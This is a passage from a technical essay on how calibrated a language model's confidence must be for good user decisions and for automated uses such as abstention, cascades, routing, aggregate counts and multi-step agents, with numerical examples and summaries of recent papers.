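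A user with finer choices does have swap regret. If the user picks a stake $s$ between 0 and 1 and receives $1-(s-y)^2$, the best stake for someone who trusts the model is $s = c$, so each confidence level leads to a different action. Replacing the stake $c$ with $a_c$ would raise the average payoff on answers given with confidence $c$ by $(c - a_c)^2$, which is above zero.

### Calibration decision loss

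No real model is perfectly calibrated, so users also need to know how much payoff they can lose from a given amount of miscalibration. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, start with a single decision task and ask how much the user's average payoff would rise if someone replaced each confidence with the observed accuracy at that level. If a mistake subtracts 10 from the payoff, the rise is 1.00 per answer for model C and 1.40 for D. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such rise over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so in a task whose payoffs span a range of 10, the loss can be up to ten times the CDL.

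For a single task, this loss can exceed swap regret. D's user would save only 100 by checking everything they accepted, but recalibration saves 140 because it lets them treat the 0.99 answers and the 0.95 answers differently. Over all tasks, however, the largest loss equals the largest swap regret, because some users have a separate action for every level of confidence.

Hu and Wu prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

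The upper bound comes from earlier work on forecasting. An action's expected payoff is $p\,U(a,1) + (1-p)\,U(a,0)$, a straight line in $p$ whose slope lies between −1 and 1. If the true accuracy differs from the confidence by a gap $g$, the action the user chose may be worth up to $g$ less than they thought, and the best alternative up to $g$ more. The chosen action looked at least as good as the alternative, so the user loses at most $2g$. The average of $g$ over all answers is the ECE, so the average loss is at most twice the ECE. The lower bound comes from the user who picks a stake, whose average loss is the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the ECE.

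For C, whose ECE is 0.19, the upper bound allows a loss of 3.80 per answer when costs run from 0 to 10, and our user loses 1.00. A user with different costs could lose almost twice as much, relative to the range of costs. If a mistake costs 100 and a check costs slightly more than 1, C's user still accepts every answer and loses about 19 per answer compared with checking. Rescaled to costs between 0 and 1, this loss is about 0.19, the same as C's ECE.

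When a model's confidences are spread out, ECE can greatly overstate how much miscalibration harms decisions. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.4 on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 0.6 on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the true frequency. In a numerical version of another of their examples, 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels and every one is 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the CDL is at most 0.0008, because someone choosing between two actions is misled only by forecasts within 0.01 of their threshold, about one in a hundred.

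Language models' stated confidences are seldom spread like that. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, most of the whole-number answers were 90 or higher. When confidences bunch together, one user's threshold can put a large share of the errors on the wrong side, as with model C. ECE is then a better guide to the worst case than Hu and Wu's examples suggest.

The bound limits only the loss that recalibration would remove, so it does not cover discrimination. CDL compares a user's loss before and after recalibration, so it is zero for both A and B, even though A's user loses 100 and B's loses 60. When each mistake loses the user 10, the users of C and D each lose 200. Recalibration removes 100 of that loss for C and 140 for D, leaving 100 and 60.

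### Why a good Brier score doesn't protect every user

A good Brier score does not protect everyone who acts on a forecast, even though it measures discrimination as well as calibration. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which an event happens half the time. A forecaster who always announces a probability of 0 or 1 and is right in 80% of cases gets a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from always announcing 0.5.

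Suppose a user has to bet every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against it loses 0.9 if the event happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. Someone who knows only that the event happens half the time would always bet on it and make 0.40 per round on average. Someone who follows the forecaster averages 0.30, because they bet against the event half the time and lose 0.9 on one in five of those bets. Recalibration would change the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8. Both are above the break-even probability of 0.1, so the user would bet on the event every time and average 0.40, the same as someone without the forecasts.

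Kleinberg and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any single bounded proper scoring rule. Each decision task has its own scoring rule, which is the payoff of someone who acts on the forecast as if it were true, and doing well on one rule does not ensure doing well on another.

### U-calibration and decision calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues propose a requirement that is weaker than calibration but still covers all decision tasks. It is based on external regret, which is how much higher a user's payoff would have been if they had taken the best fixed action throughout. The U-calibration error is the largest external regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from following the forecasts. If it is close to zero, no such user does noticeably worse than they would have done knowing only how often the event happens overall.

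This protects users from harm, but it can leave much of a forecast's value unused. In an example by Hu and Wu, half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0. The forecaster gives 0.75 every time the outcome is 1 and 0.25 every time it is 0. If these forecasts are a model's confidence in its answers, they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The U-calibration error is zero, because no user would do better with a constant 0.5. But a user who accepts answers with confidence above 0.20 accepts all of them, including every wrong one. Recalibration would move the forecasts to 1 and 0, and the same user would then accept only the right answers.

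The argument for accepting a weaker guarantee than calibration comes from a setting in which an adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses each outcome. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can still become calibrated over time, without knowing anything about what will happen next. However, no method can guarantee that the ECE falls as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose average U-calibration error does.

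Later work has weakened this case. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, found that every user's swap regret can shrink at close to that rate if forecasts are unbiased on a well-chosen collection of events, even if they are not fully calibrated. Hu and Wu then removed a dependence on the number of actions and achieved a CDL of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. A forecaster can therefore give users the stronger protection almost as quickly. A developer who tests a finished language model on a fixed set of questions faces no adversary, and the definitions matter more than these rates.

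Decision calibration weakens the demand in another way, by considering only particular users. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, build on it. For confidence in answers, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y - c \;\big|\; \text{the user's best action at } c \text{ is } a\,\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

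A user who either accepts or checks each answer needs average confidence to equal accuracy only within two groups, the answers they accept and the answers they check. Suppose model B relabelled its weaker group at random, giving half the answers a confidence of 0.52 and the other half 0.72, with about 62% right in each half. B would no longer be calibrated, but a user who accepts answers above 0.9 would make the same decisions as before. A user who accepts answers above 0.7 would now accept 25 that they ought to check.

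Tang and colleagues prove that small violations of decision calibration cause only small swap regret for the users it covers. Checking decision calibration also takes less data, since the tester estimates one average per action instead of one per level of confidence. But the developer has to know the users' payoffs, which a company selling a general-purpose model usually doesn't.

### A calibrated supplier with its own interests

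Tang and colleagues study a sender that chooses among decision-calibrated predictors to suit its own aims. The sender might be a government agency that publishes crop forecasts partly to influence what farmers plant. It can do a lot to further those aims without breaking calibration.

Suppose a supplier has model B's information and wants customers to accept as many answers as possible, perhaps because checking makes the product look unreliable. It mixes 14 random answers from the weaker group with the 50 from the stronger group and labels all 64 with their joint accuracy, which is just over 0.90. The other 36 keep the label 0.62. Both labels are accurate, so the model is still calibrated on average. But a user who loses 10 on each mistake now accepts 64 answers instead of 50, and their total loss rises from 60 to about 99, almost as much as with model A.

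This user has no swap regret, and no calibration measure would detect what the supplier did. A measure of discrimination would, because the AUROC falls from 0.78 to about 0.70. Requiring calibration alone therefore protects customers from miscalibrated probabilities, but it doesn't prevent a supplier from making calibrated probabilities less informative.

### Measuring the guarantee on a finite test

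A developer who wants to publish a CDL has to estimate it from a sample, and Bairaktari and colleagues show that the estimate can't be trusted if users act on the exact confidence. If each exact value occurs only once in a test, the observed accuracy at that value is either 0 or 1, so recalibrating on the test set appears to predict every outcome perfectly. In their example, the predictions are calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The true CDL is zero, but the CDL measured on a sample of any size is at least 1/9.

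One response is to use a measure that changes only slightly when the confidences change slightly. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows how such a measure can mislead. One example is the distance to calibration, which is the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become calibrated. If a forecaster announces a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every wet one, with equally many of each, this distance is only 0.0001, because a constant 50% would be calibrated. But anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

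Hartline and colleagues fix this by adding random noise to the forecasts before anyone uses them. The noise hides which side of 50% the original forecast was on, so the umbrella carrier does about as well as they would with a constant forecast of 50%. If the distance to calibration is $\epsilon$, the noisy forecasts have an ECE and a CDL of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no method that adjusts forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better order.

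Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round the confidence before acting on it. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), randomly rounds each confidence to one of the two nearest points on a grid, so that the average doesn't change. The SCDL is roughly the CDL of the rounded values, with the grid spacing chosen to match the size of the loss. A user who rounds the same way has swap regret of at most four times the SCDL, whatever their payoffs.

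With $T$ test answers, the error in estimating SCDL shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For ECE with a well-chosen number of bins, the same kind of guarantee gives an error bound that shrinks more slowly, like $1/T^{1/3}$. SCDL's advantage may appear only on very large tests, because at 10,000 answers the logarithmic factor is about 9, which more than cancels the advantage if we ignore unknown constants. In experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, however, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

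They also compare SCDL with the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues, which is as easy to estimate but considers only corrections that preserve the order of the confidences, as Platt scaling does. When the best correction did not preserve the order, SCDL still tracked swap regret but the cutoff error did not. Assuming that the best correction preserves the order would be risky for a model whose faults differ between kinds of question.

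### When the user knows something the model doesn't

All of these guarantees assume that the user acts on the model's confidence alone. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argues on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science* that under this assumption the sufficiency of calibration "can seem to border on tautological". If we judge decisions by their average payoff and the user sees only the prediction, accurate probabilities are of course all the user needs.

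This is fair to the half of Foster and Vohra's theorem that runs from calibration to good decisions, which takes only a few lines to prove. The converse and the bounds on CDL are more informative, because they show that any miscalibration hurts some possible user and limit how much it can hurt. Hullman's main concern, however, is the assumption. Organisations often keep a human expert in the process because the expert may know things that the model doesn't, such as a patient's mood. If nobody expected the expert to have such knowledge, she writes, "we could just automate things".

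Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibration can be insufficient for a user who forms their own confidence before seeing the model's and combines the two sensibly. Sensibly here means that higher confidence from either source never makes the user less willing to act. The table adds numbers to the smallest example in their proof. A doctor is deciding whether to treat patients. Each of the six filled cells represents the same number of patients and gives the share who would benefit.

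| Doctor's own confidence | Model: 0.40 | Model: 0.50 | Model: 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the averages of its three columns are 40%, 50% and 80%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, with 20%, 50% and 60% of patients benefiting at the three levels. Someone who knew the whole table would make the right decision for 80% of patients. But to do so when the model gives 0.50, they would have to treat patients about whom the doctor is moderately confident and not treat those about whom the doctor is highly confident. A doctor who combines the two confidences sensibly will not do that, and can be right for at most 70% of patients, which is still better than the 60% that either the doctor or the model would achieve alone.

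Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez admit that the example is artificial, but the result holds with only one such reversal, with the true frequencies on opposite sides of the user's threshold. A reversal can occur even if the model gives the exact probability for everything it can observe, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things the model can't observe. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found at least one reversal in each of four tasks in existing data on people assisted by classifiers, though some cells held few answers and some reversals may be due to chance.

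They call a model aligned with its user if the true frequency of the outcome never falls when the model's confidence and the user's both rise. Some sensible way of combining the two confidences is then optimal. A developer can achieve this alignment through multicalibration, which means calibrating the model separately at each level of the user's own confidence. In the table, the model would then give 0.20 or 0.80 in every cell, and a doctor who simply followed it would be right for 80% of patients.

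This remedy has a practical drawback, because the system must ask for the doctor's confidence before giving its own. It also works by restoring the original assumption. Once the model's number accounts for the doctor's confidence, that confidence adds nothing further, and the doctor can again act on the number alone. The number still leaves out anything the doctor knows that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

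Without multicalibration, users might learn from experience how to combine their own confidence with the model's. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse the loss users incur while learning. With three levels of their own confidence and 101 possible values from the model, a user has to learn what to do in 303 situations, and the total loss over $T$ decisions grows at least like $\sqrt{303\,T}$ in the worst case. If the model is aligned with the user, the user only has to learn three thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, and the loss grows like $\sqrt{3\,T\log T}$.

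Both results assume that users find out afterwards what the right decision was, whatever they did. This assumption holds for a trader who can see what happened to a stock they didn't buy, but not for the user at the start of this section, who may never discover that an answer they accepted was wrong.

### What "sufficient for good decisions" means

Hullman adds that calibration doesn't justify any individual decision. Models A and B are both calibrated, but A gives an answer a probability of 0.80 and B gives it 0.98. A user who has to defend accepting that answer can't do so by showing that both models' probabilities are right on average. A doctor accused of negligence has the same problem, because the question will be whether the available information allowed a better decision for that patient.

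Calibration guarantees that a user cannot raise their average payoff by treating 80% confidence as any other probability, provided they know what they gain or lose from each outcome, see only the confidence, and face questions like those on which the model is calibrated. A's user can therefore act correctly from the first answer, while C's user would first have to learn from past mistakes that 0.99 means 80%. The quality of these decisions still depends on how informative the confidence is. For a user who loses 10 on each mistake, using B's confidence instead of A's raises the total payoff by 40 per 100 answers.

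## Which automated uses need calibrated numbers

Calibration protects every possible user, but a piece of software usually uses a model's confidence for one particular purpose. Squaring every confidence, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, tests whether that purpose depends on calibration. The order of the answers stays the same, but a calibrated model becomes badly underconfident. If the software still makes the same decisions, it depends only on the ranking.

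### Abstaining on the least certain answers

Suppose a company lets a model answer customers' questions, but its staff take over the tenth on which the model is least confident. Squaring the confidences wouldn't change which questions the staff receive, because it keeps them in the same order. The staff catch more errors if wrong answers are concentrated in that tenth. Model A, which is calibrated but gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, would send them a random tenth, with 20% of the answers wrong. Model D, which is overconfident, would send them answers from its weaker group, with 38% wrong.

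The same applies to parts of an answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to break a long answer into separate claims and attach a confidence to each, so that software can drop the claims below a cut-off. On one of the paper's benchmarks, a true claim received higher confidence than a false one about two times in three (an AUROC of 0.667). Such a filter removes some errors but also many true claims.

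A system can even decide when to abstain without using a number. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer and a second questions it, then accepts or rejects it. On 77% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first model kept its answer and the second accepted it. Of these answers, 84.2% were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers accepted by some weaker pairs of models were no more accurate than the rest, or were less accurate, and rescaling the verdicts could not have fixed this.

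Choosing the most confident of several answers from the same model also depends on ranking. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which several copies of a model discuss a problem. In each round, every copy proposes an answer with a confidence, and the software lets the most confident copy speak. With the open model gpt-oss-120b on olympiad maths, the most confident copy was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a copy picked at random. Always picking a right answer when there was one would have given 54.9%. With Gemma 4 31B, the most confident copy was right 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a random one. Recalibration reduced the Gemma model's ECE on these problems from 0.443 to 0.001, but the AUROC afterwards was still 0.53, so almost perfect calibration would have given the software little basis for choosing.

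A high AUROC can be misleading if it isn't measured among the answers that the software chooses between. Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate predictor of correctness for gpt-oss-120b, which raised the AUROC over all answers from 0.72 to 0.81 but picked right answers no more often than before. Its most useful input was the number of rounds the discussion had lasted, which is the same for every copy in a round and so can't by itself distinguish their answers.

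### A clinical study that seems to disagree

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) attributes failures of abstention to miscalibration. Its models use an intensive-care patient's records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions the patient has. Each model abstains on the patients it is most uncertain about, and the study measures how well the model separates the remaining patients who have a condition from those who don't. For many conditions, abstention did not help or made the results worse. In all three model designs that combined records and X-rays, abstention tended to do worst for the conditions with the highest calibration error among patients who had them.

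This may not show that ranking is insufficient, because the study uses an unusual calibration measure. It groups patients by whether they turn out to have the condition, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition, and a model with no other information predicts "no" for everyone with 93% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but every prediction is wrong for the patients who have the condition, so the calibration error in that group is 0.93. The study's figures often look like this. For one condition, the model that used only patients' records had an overall ECE of 0.006, but an error of 0.92 among patients with the condition and 0.07 among the others. When a condition is rare, a high error among the patients who have it mostly means that the model can't tell who has it, so it is unsurprising that abstention works badly.

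The results of two changes that Lechuga López and colleagues made to one of the models fit this reading. Temperature scaling lowered the model's overall ECE slightly, from 0.021 to 0.020, and left its AUROC under abstention at 0.705. That AUROC could hardly have changed, because the patients whose probabilities were closest to one half before scaling were still closest after it. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUROC under abstention to 0.764, although the overall ECE rose to 0.049. This second result is weak evidence, since they describe the gains across models and conditions as small and rarely significant.

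Miscalibration can nevertheless spoil abstention in a yes/no task like this one, because the model's confidence in its answer depends on how far its probability of "yes" is from one half. Suppose it gives one patient 0.45 and another 0.70. It predicts "no" for the first with 55% confidence and "yes" for the second with 70%, so it abstains on the first. If 20% of patients given 0.45 have the condition and 55% of those given 0.70 do, the "no" is right 80% of the time and the "yes" only 55%, so the model abstained on the wrong patient. It ranked the patients correctly by their risk of having the condition, but abstention requires ranking them by the chance that the model's answer is right. Recalibrating the probability of "yes" would fix this.

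### Fitted thresholds and computed thresholds

Most software accepts an answer when the model's confidence is above some threshold, rather than abstaining on a fixed share of answers. Whether the software needs calibrated numbers depends on where the threshold comes from.

A developer with labelled examples can try different thresholds and keep the best. Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1 and each mistake as a loss of 10. A user who trusts model D's confidence accepts everything and loses 200 per 100 answers. With the threshold at 97%, the user accepts only the 0.99 group and loses 60, the same as with the calibrated model B. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) makes the general point that rescaling the scores without changing their order can leave every decision the same if the developer then refits the threshold.

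The labelled set does not need to be huge. *RouteNLP* (2026) fits thresholds on 500 examples for each combination of task and model, aiming to keep the chance that an answer is both inadequate and accepted at 5% or less. That guarantee is an average over all questions and, like calibration, it stops holding when new questions no longer resemble the ones used for fitting.

Without labelled examples, a developer has to calculate the threshold from the costs, and the calculation treats confidence as a probability. Jiang and colleagues show that a threshold set this way can let through many wrong answers. The copies of gpt-oss-120b gave 23,391 usable answers, with an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 52%. Keeping the answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 retained 75% of them, and only 59% of those were right. After recalibration, the same threshold retained 14% of the answers,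 and 91% of those were right. The AUROC was 0.72 before and after recalibration. A developer with labelled examples could have obtained nearly the same 14% by raising the threshold on the original confidences.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) goes further and calls a threshold "meaningless" unless the confidence is calibrated, though it leaves the test to future work. This claim is too strong for a fitted threshold. The paper's example is a small model that states a confidence of 1.0 and is wrong nearly half the time. No threshold works for this model because all its confidence values are the same. Recalibrating them to the model's accuracy would not help, because they would still be identical.

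Calibration also has an advantage when labels are available but the stakes vary from case to case. Suppose checking an answer always costs $1, while a mistake costs anywhere from $2 to $100. In D's weaker group, 38% of answers are wrong, so accepting one unchecked is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about $2.60. A user who trusts D's stated confidence of 0.95 would accept it whenever a mistake costs less than $20. No single threshold on D's confidence fixes this, because the best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Recalibrating D once, with the same labels, gives the right decision at every cost.

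### Passing questions from a cheap model to a costly one

Many companies save money with a cascade, which gives each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a costlier one if the cheap model's confidence is low. Elbakoury and colleagues show that calibration alone saves very little. In their example, the cheap model gets 90% of questions right, the costly one gets 99% right at 25 times the price, and the company wants 98% overall. Software that gives every question a 0.90 chance of success with the cheap model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which questions to pass on. It has to send 88.9% of questions to the costly model, which saves about 11%. Software that could identify the cheap model's mistakes would have to send fewer than 9%.

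Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves a formula for what the ranking is worth. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the cheap and the costly model. Compare a cascade that passes on the questions with the lowest confidence with one that passes on the same number at random. Averaged over all shares of questions passed on, the gain in accuracy is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) - a_2(1-a_2)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

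$\text{AUROC}_1$ measures how well the cheap model's confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ measures how well that same confidence separates the costly model's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula does not include calibration. If the accuracies are 0.7 and 0.9, $\text{AUROC}_1$ is 0.8 and $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.5, the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If $\text{AUROC}_2$ is also 0.8, the gain falls to 3.6 points, because the costly model now often gets the questions passed to it wrong too.

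In Bouchard's experiments with eight models and five benchmarks, cascades of two models beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. A third or later model added almost nothing. Other studies found that the models in a cascade can struggle with the same items. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that passing the least confident 20–30% of items to the next model worked best for some types of error, but for another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades starting with Jev gained little, partly because Jev seldom got right what the second model got wrong.

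In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026) at Walmart directly compared calibration with ranking. They built a cascade of three models that rate, on a five-point scale, how well a product fits a search. They fitted several kinds of recalibration on 50,000 labelled pairs and tested the cascade on another 50,000.

| Recalibration | ECE | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
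| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5% |
| Platt scaling | 0.027 | 88.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.010 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression, separately for each predicted rating | 0.017 | 89.1% |

The four methods that treat all ratings alike have the same accuracy, although their ECE varies by a factor of four. The best cascade has a higher ECE than two of them. The models were overconfident when they predicted an extreme rating and underconfident when they predicted a middle one, so using separate curves for different ratings can improve the ranking by moving an answer with a middle rating above one with an extreme rating. The gain of 0.6 points is small but statistically significant. With or without recalibration, the cascade costs half as much as running the largest model on everything.

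Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, concludes the opposite, that calibration is the part of a cascade worth engineering. Kotte used a two-model cascade to extract camera settings and similar details from 75,000 photo searches. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and a fitted threshold then cut costs by 31% compared with using only the large model, at slightly lower accuracy. But isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, so any threshold on the recalibrated score corresponds to one on the raw score that passes on the same questions. A developer could have made the same saving without calibration by choosing the right threshold on the raw score. One of Kotte's comparison cascades does use the raw score, with a threshold chosen by a different rule, and it saved 28% at the same accuracy. Since recalibration does not reorder the questions, the difference must come from how the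 two thresholds were chosen. Both savings are also too high, because Kotte counts only the large model's cost for the questions it receives, although the small model has to process them first to produce the score. Adding that cost reduces the savings to about 13% and 8%.

Calibration matters when software compares the confidence of two different models. Suppose a small and a large model give confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 on one question, and 0.70 and 0.90 on another. The gap in confidence is larger on the second question. But if the true chances of success are 0.60 and 0.90 on the first question, and 0.50 and 0.70 on the second, the large model helps more on the first. Each model ranks its own answers correctly, but the comparison fails because the same confidence means a different chance of success for each model.

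*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests routing of this kind with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on five benchmarks of code, maths, science and general knowledge. Hao and colleagues recalibrated both models on half of the data and sorted the questions into bins by the small model's confidence. For each bin, they calculated how far the large model's average confidence exceeded the small model's. The small model answers each new question first. If the small model's confidence falls in a bin where this difference is small, the software keeps the answer. Otherwise, it calls the large model.

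On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, recalibration reduced the ECE on unseen questions from 0.183 to 0.090. Routing with recalibrated confidence was more accurate than routing with raw confidence on all five benchmarks, whatever share of the questions the small model handled. Hao and colleagues show this advantage only as curves, so its size is hard to judge. The choice of recalibration method made little difference to how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the routing closed. On this measure, averaged over budgets, random routing scores 0.5, and three methods scored between 0.700 and 0.702 on MMLU and between 0.749 and 0.759 on a set of school maths problems.

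This is good evidence that calibration helps when software subtracts one model's confidence from another's, but it doesn't show that a cascade has to work that way. Hao and colleagues could have used their recalibration labels to measure both models' accuracy in each bin, then routed by that.

Combining several models' verdicts also depends on the actual numbers. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and two models with independent errors put the probability of "yes" at 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of 0.90. If the first model's 0.8 should have been 0.6, the right figure is 0.78. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) combines calls to several models into one probability, with an ECE of at most 0.021 on six tasks and 0.052 on a seventh. Using the share of models that voted "yes" as the probability gave an ECE between 0.048 and 0.246.

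A cascade can also make a calibrated model miscalibrated. The second model may be calibrated over all questions, but it receives only those on which the first was unsure, and on these the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence may be right less than 90% of the time. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani and Joshi (2026) found this kind of effect in Microsoft's advertising system, where several stages of selection come between the model that scores an ad's relevance and the auction that uses the score. Recalibrating at the point of decision reduced the ECE there by 60–80% in a live test and made the auction more efficient. A developer who needs calibrated numbers therefore has to check them where the software uses them.

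### Estimating totals from uncertain labels

Some software uses a model's answers only in aggregate. A researcher might have a model read a million news articles to estimate how many describe a protest. Suppose the model gives 900 articles a probability of 0.1, another 100 a probability of 0.8, and the rest 0. Counting the articles above 0.5 gives 100. Adding up the probabilities gives 170, which is the better estimate if the probabilities are calibrated, because about 90 of the articles given 0.1 do describe a protest. Squaring the probabilities would keep the articles in the same order but reduce the total to 73, so a ranking alone can't provide the estimate.

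If errors are independent, the estimated total and its variance are

$$\sum_i c_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i c_i(1-c_i).$$

Model A estimates 80 right answers out of 100, with a 95% interval of about 72 to 88. Model C estimates 99, with an interval of roughly 97 to 100, when the actual number is 80. Overconfidence raised model C's estimate and made its interval much too narrow.

Estimating a total requires less than full calibration. The confidences only have to be right on average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Discrimination hardly matters either, since A estimates the total as well as B does. Comparing months or countries requires more, because a model that gave every article the overall share of protests as its probability would show no trend. To measure a trend, the researcher needs probabilities that are right on average within each month, which is a mild form of multicalibration.

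Nguyen and O'Connor's study of political events shows what calibrated probabilities add. They counted how many *New York Times* articles in each quarter described a given country as attacking someone, using 193,403 articles from 1987 to 2007. One article from 1990, for example, says that "Mr. Hussein" might attack Saudi Arabia, and it counts towards Iraq only if the software links him to "President Saddam Hussein of Iraq" earlier in the article. The software made that link in half of its sampled readings. Nguyen and O'Connor drew 100 readings of every article and plotted each quarter's average count with a 95% interval.

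For the United States between 1993 and 1996, the average varied between one and five articles a quarter, but the intervals were so wide that the changes could have been noise. In mid-1999, during the war between NATO and Yugoslavia, using only the most likely reading of each article would have suggested that the newspaper reported one side's attacks more often, but the two intervals overlapped too much to support that conclusion. An overconfident model would have produced narrower intervals and might have made both patterns look real.

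Nguyen and O'Connor had some reason to trust the intervals. On labelled articles, the software's probability that two phrases referred to the same thing had a calibration error below one percentage point. But a count can depend on a long chain of such links, and good calibration for pairs does not guarantee it for chains. The intervals also leave out other mistakes. For example, the sentence about Mr. Hussein reports a fear of an attack, but the software counts it as an attack whenever it makes the link.

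### Agents that take many steps

Chains are a larger problem for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching, editing files and running programs. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and the agent gives each a confidence of 0.99. The implied chance of success is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. If each step actually succeeds 95% of the time, the real chance is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. An error of 4 points per step, which would look small as an ECE, becomes an error of 46 points for the task.

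*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibrating every step does not solve this, because steps are seldom independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, so a confidence of 0.95 per step is calibrated. Multiplying those confidences over a 20-step task gives a 36% chance of success, but the agent completes 95% of its tasks. Agents also repair some of their mistakes, so a failed step does not always mean a failed task.

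Recent work therefore tries to estimate the probability that the whole task succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the confidences of the steps to one number by taking the last, the lowest or the average. If all 20 steps of a task have a confidence of 0.99, all three methods give 0.99. They can rank attempts, but they ignore how the risk of failure compounds over steps unless they are recalibrated on the outcomes of whole tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses a proper scoring rule to fit a function that predicts the probability of success from the record of an attempt, but the datasets are small because attempts take a long time to collect.

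*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state at every step how likely it is to complete the task. This avoids the need to judge whether a single step was right, which is often unclear when several routes lead to the goal. The paper also warns against pooling confidences across steps and tasks. If long attempts fail more often, an agent whose confidence simply dropped with every step would appear to predict its failures.

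Whether an agent needs calibration or only a ranking depends on what the software does with the number. If the software uses it only to choose which finished work people review, a ranking with a fitted threshold is enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 audits of patients' records, in which an agent decides, for example, whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each of 16 agents, they fitted a threshold on some of the cases, sent conclusions with lower confidence to a human reviewer, and tested the method on other cases. GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate on its own and Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Squaring either agent's confidences and refitting the threshold would not have changed these figures, because squaring keeps the cases in the same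 order. The figures depend on an assumption about how often the reviewers are right.

An agent needs calibrated confidence when it has to decide in the middle of a task whether to call a tool or ask for help. A web search may cost a fraction of a cent, while a question to a person may hold up the work for an hour. A mistake may waste a minute or delete a customer's files. The right confidence threshold changes from step to step, and nobody can fit one for every combination of these consequences, so the agent has to weigh its chance of error against the stakes. Its confidence has to be calibrated for the specific event that matters to the decision. Before deleting files, this is the chance that the deletion is a mistake, which may be quite different from the chance that the whole task fails.

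| Use | What it needs from confidence |
|---|---|
| Abstaining on the least certain tenth | A ranking of answers by their chance of being right |
| Picking the most confident of several answers from one model | A ranking that holds among answers to the same question |
| Accepting answers above a fitted threshold | A ranking, plus labelled examples like the new questions |
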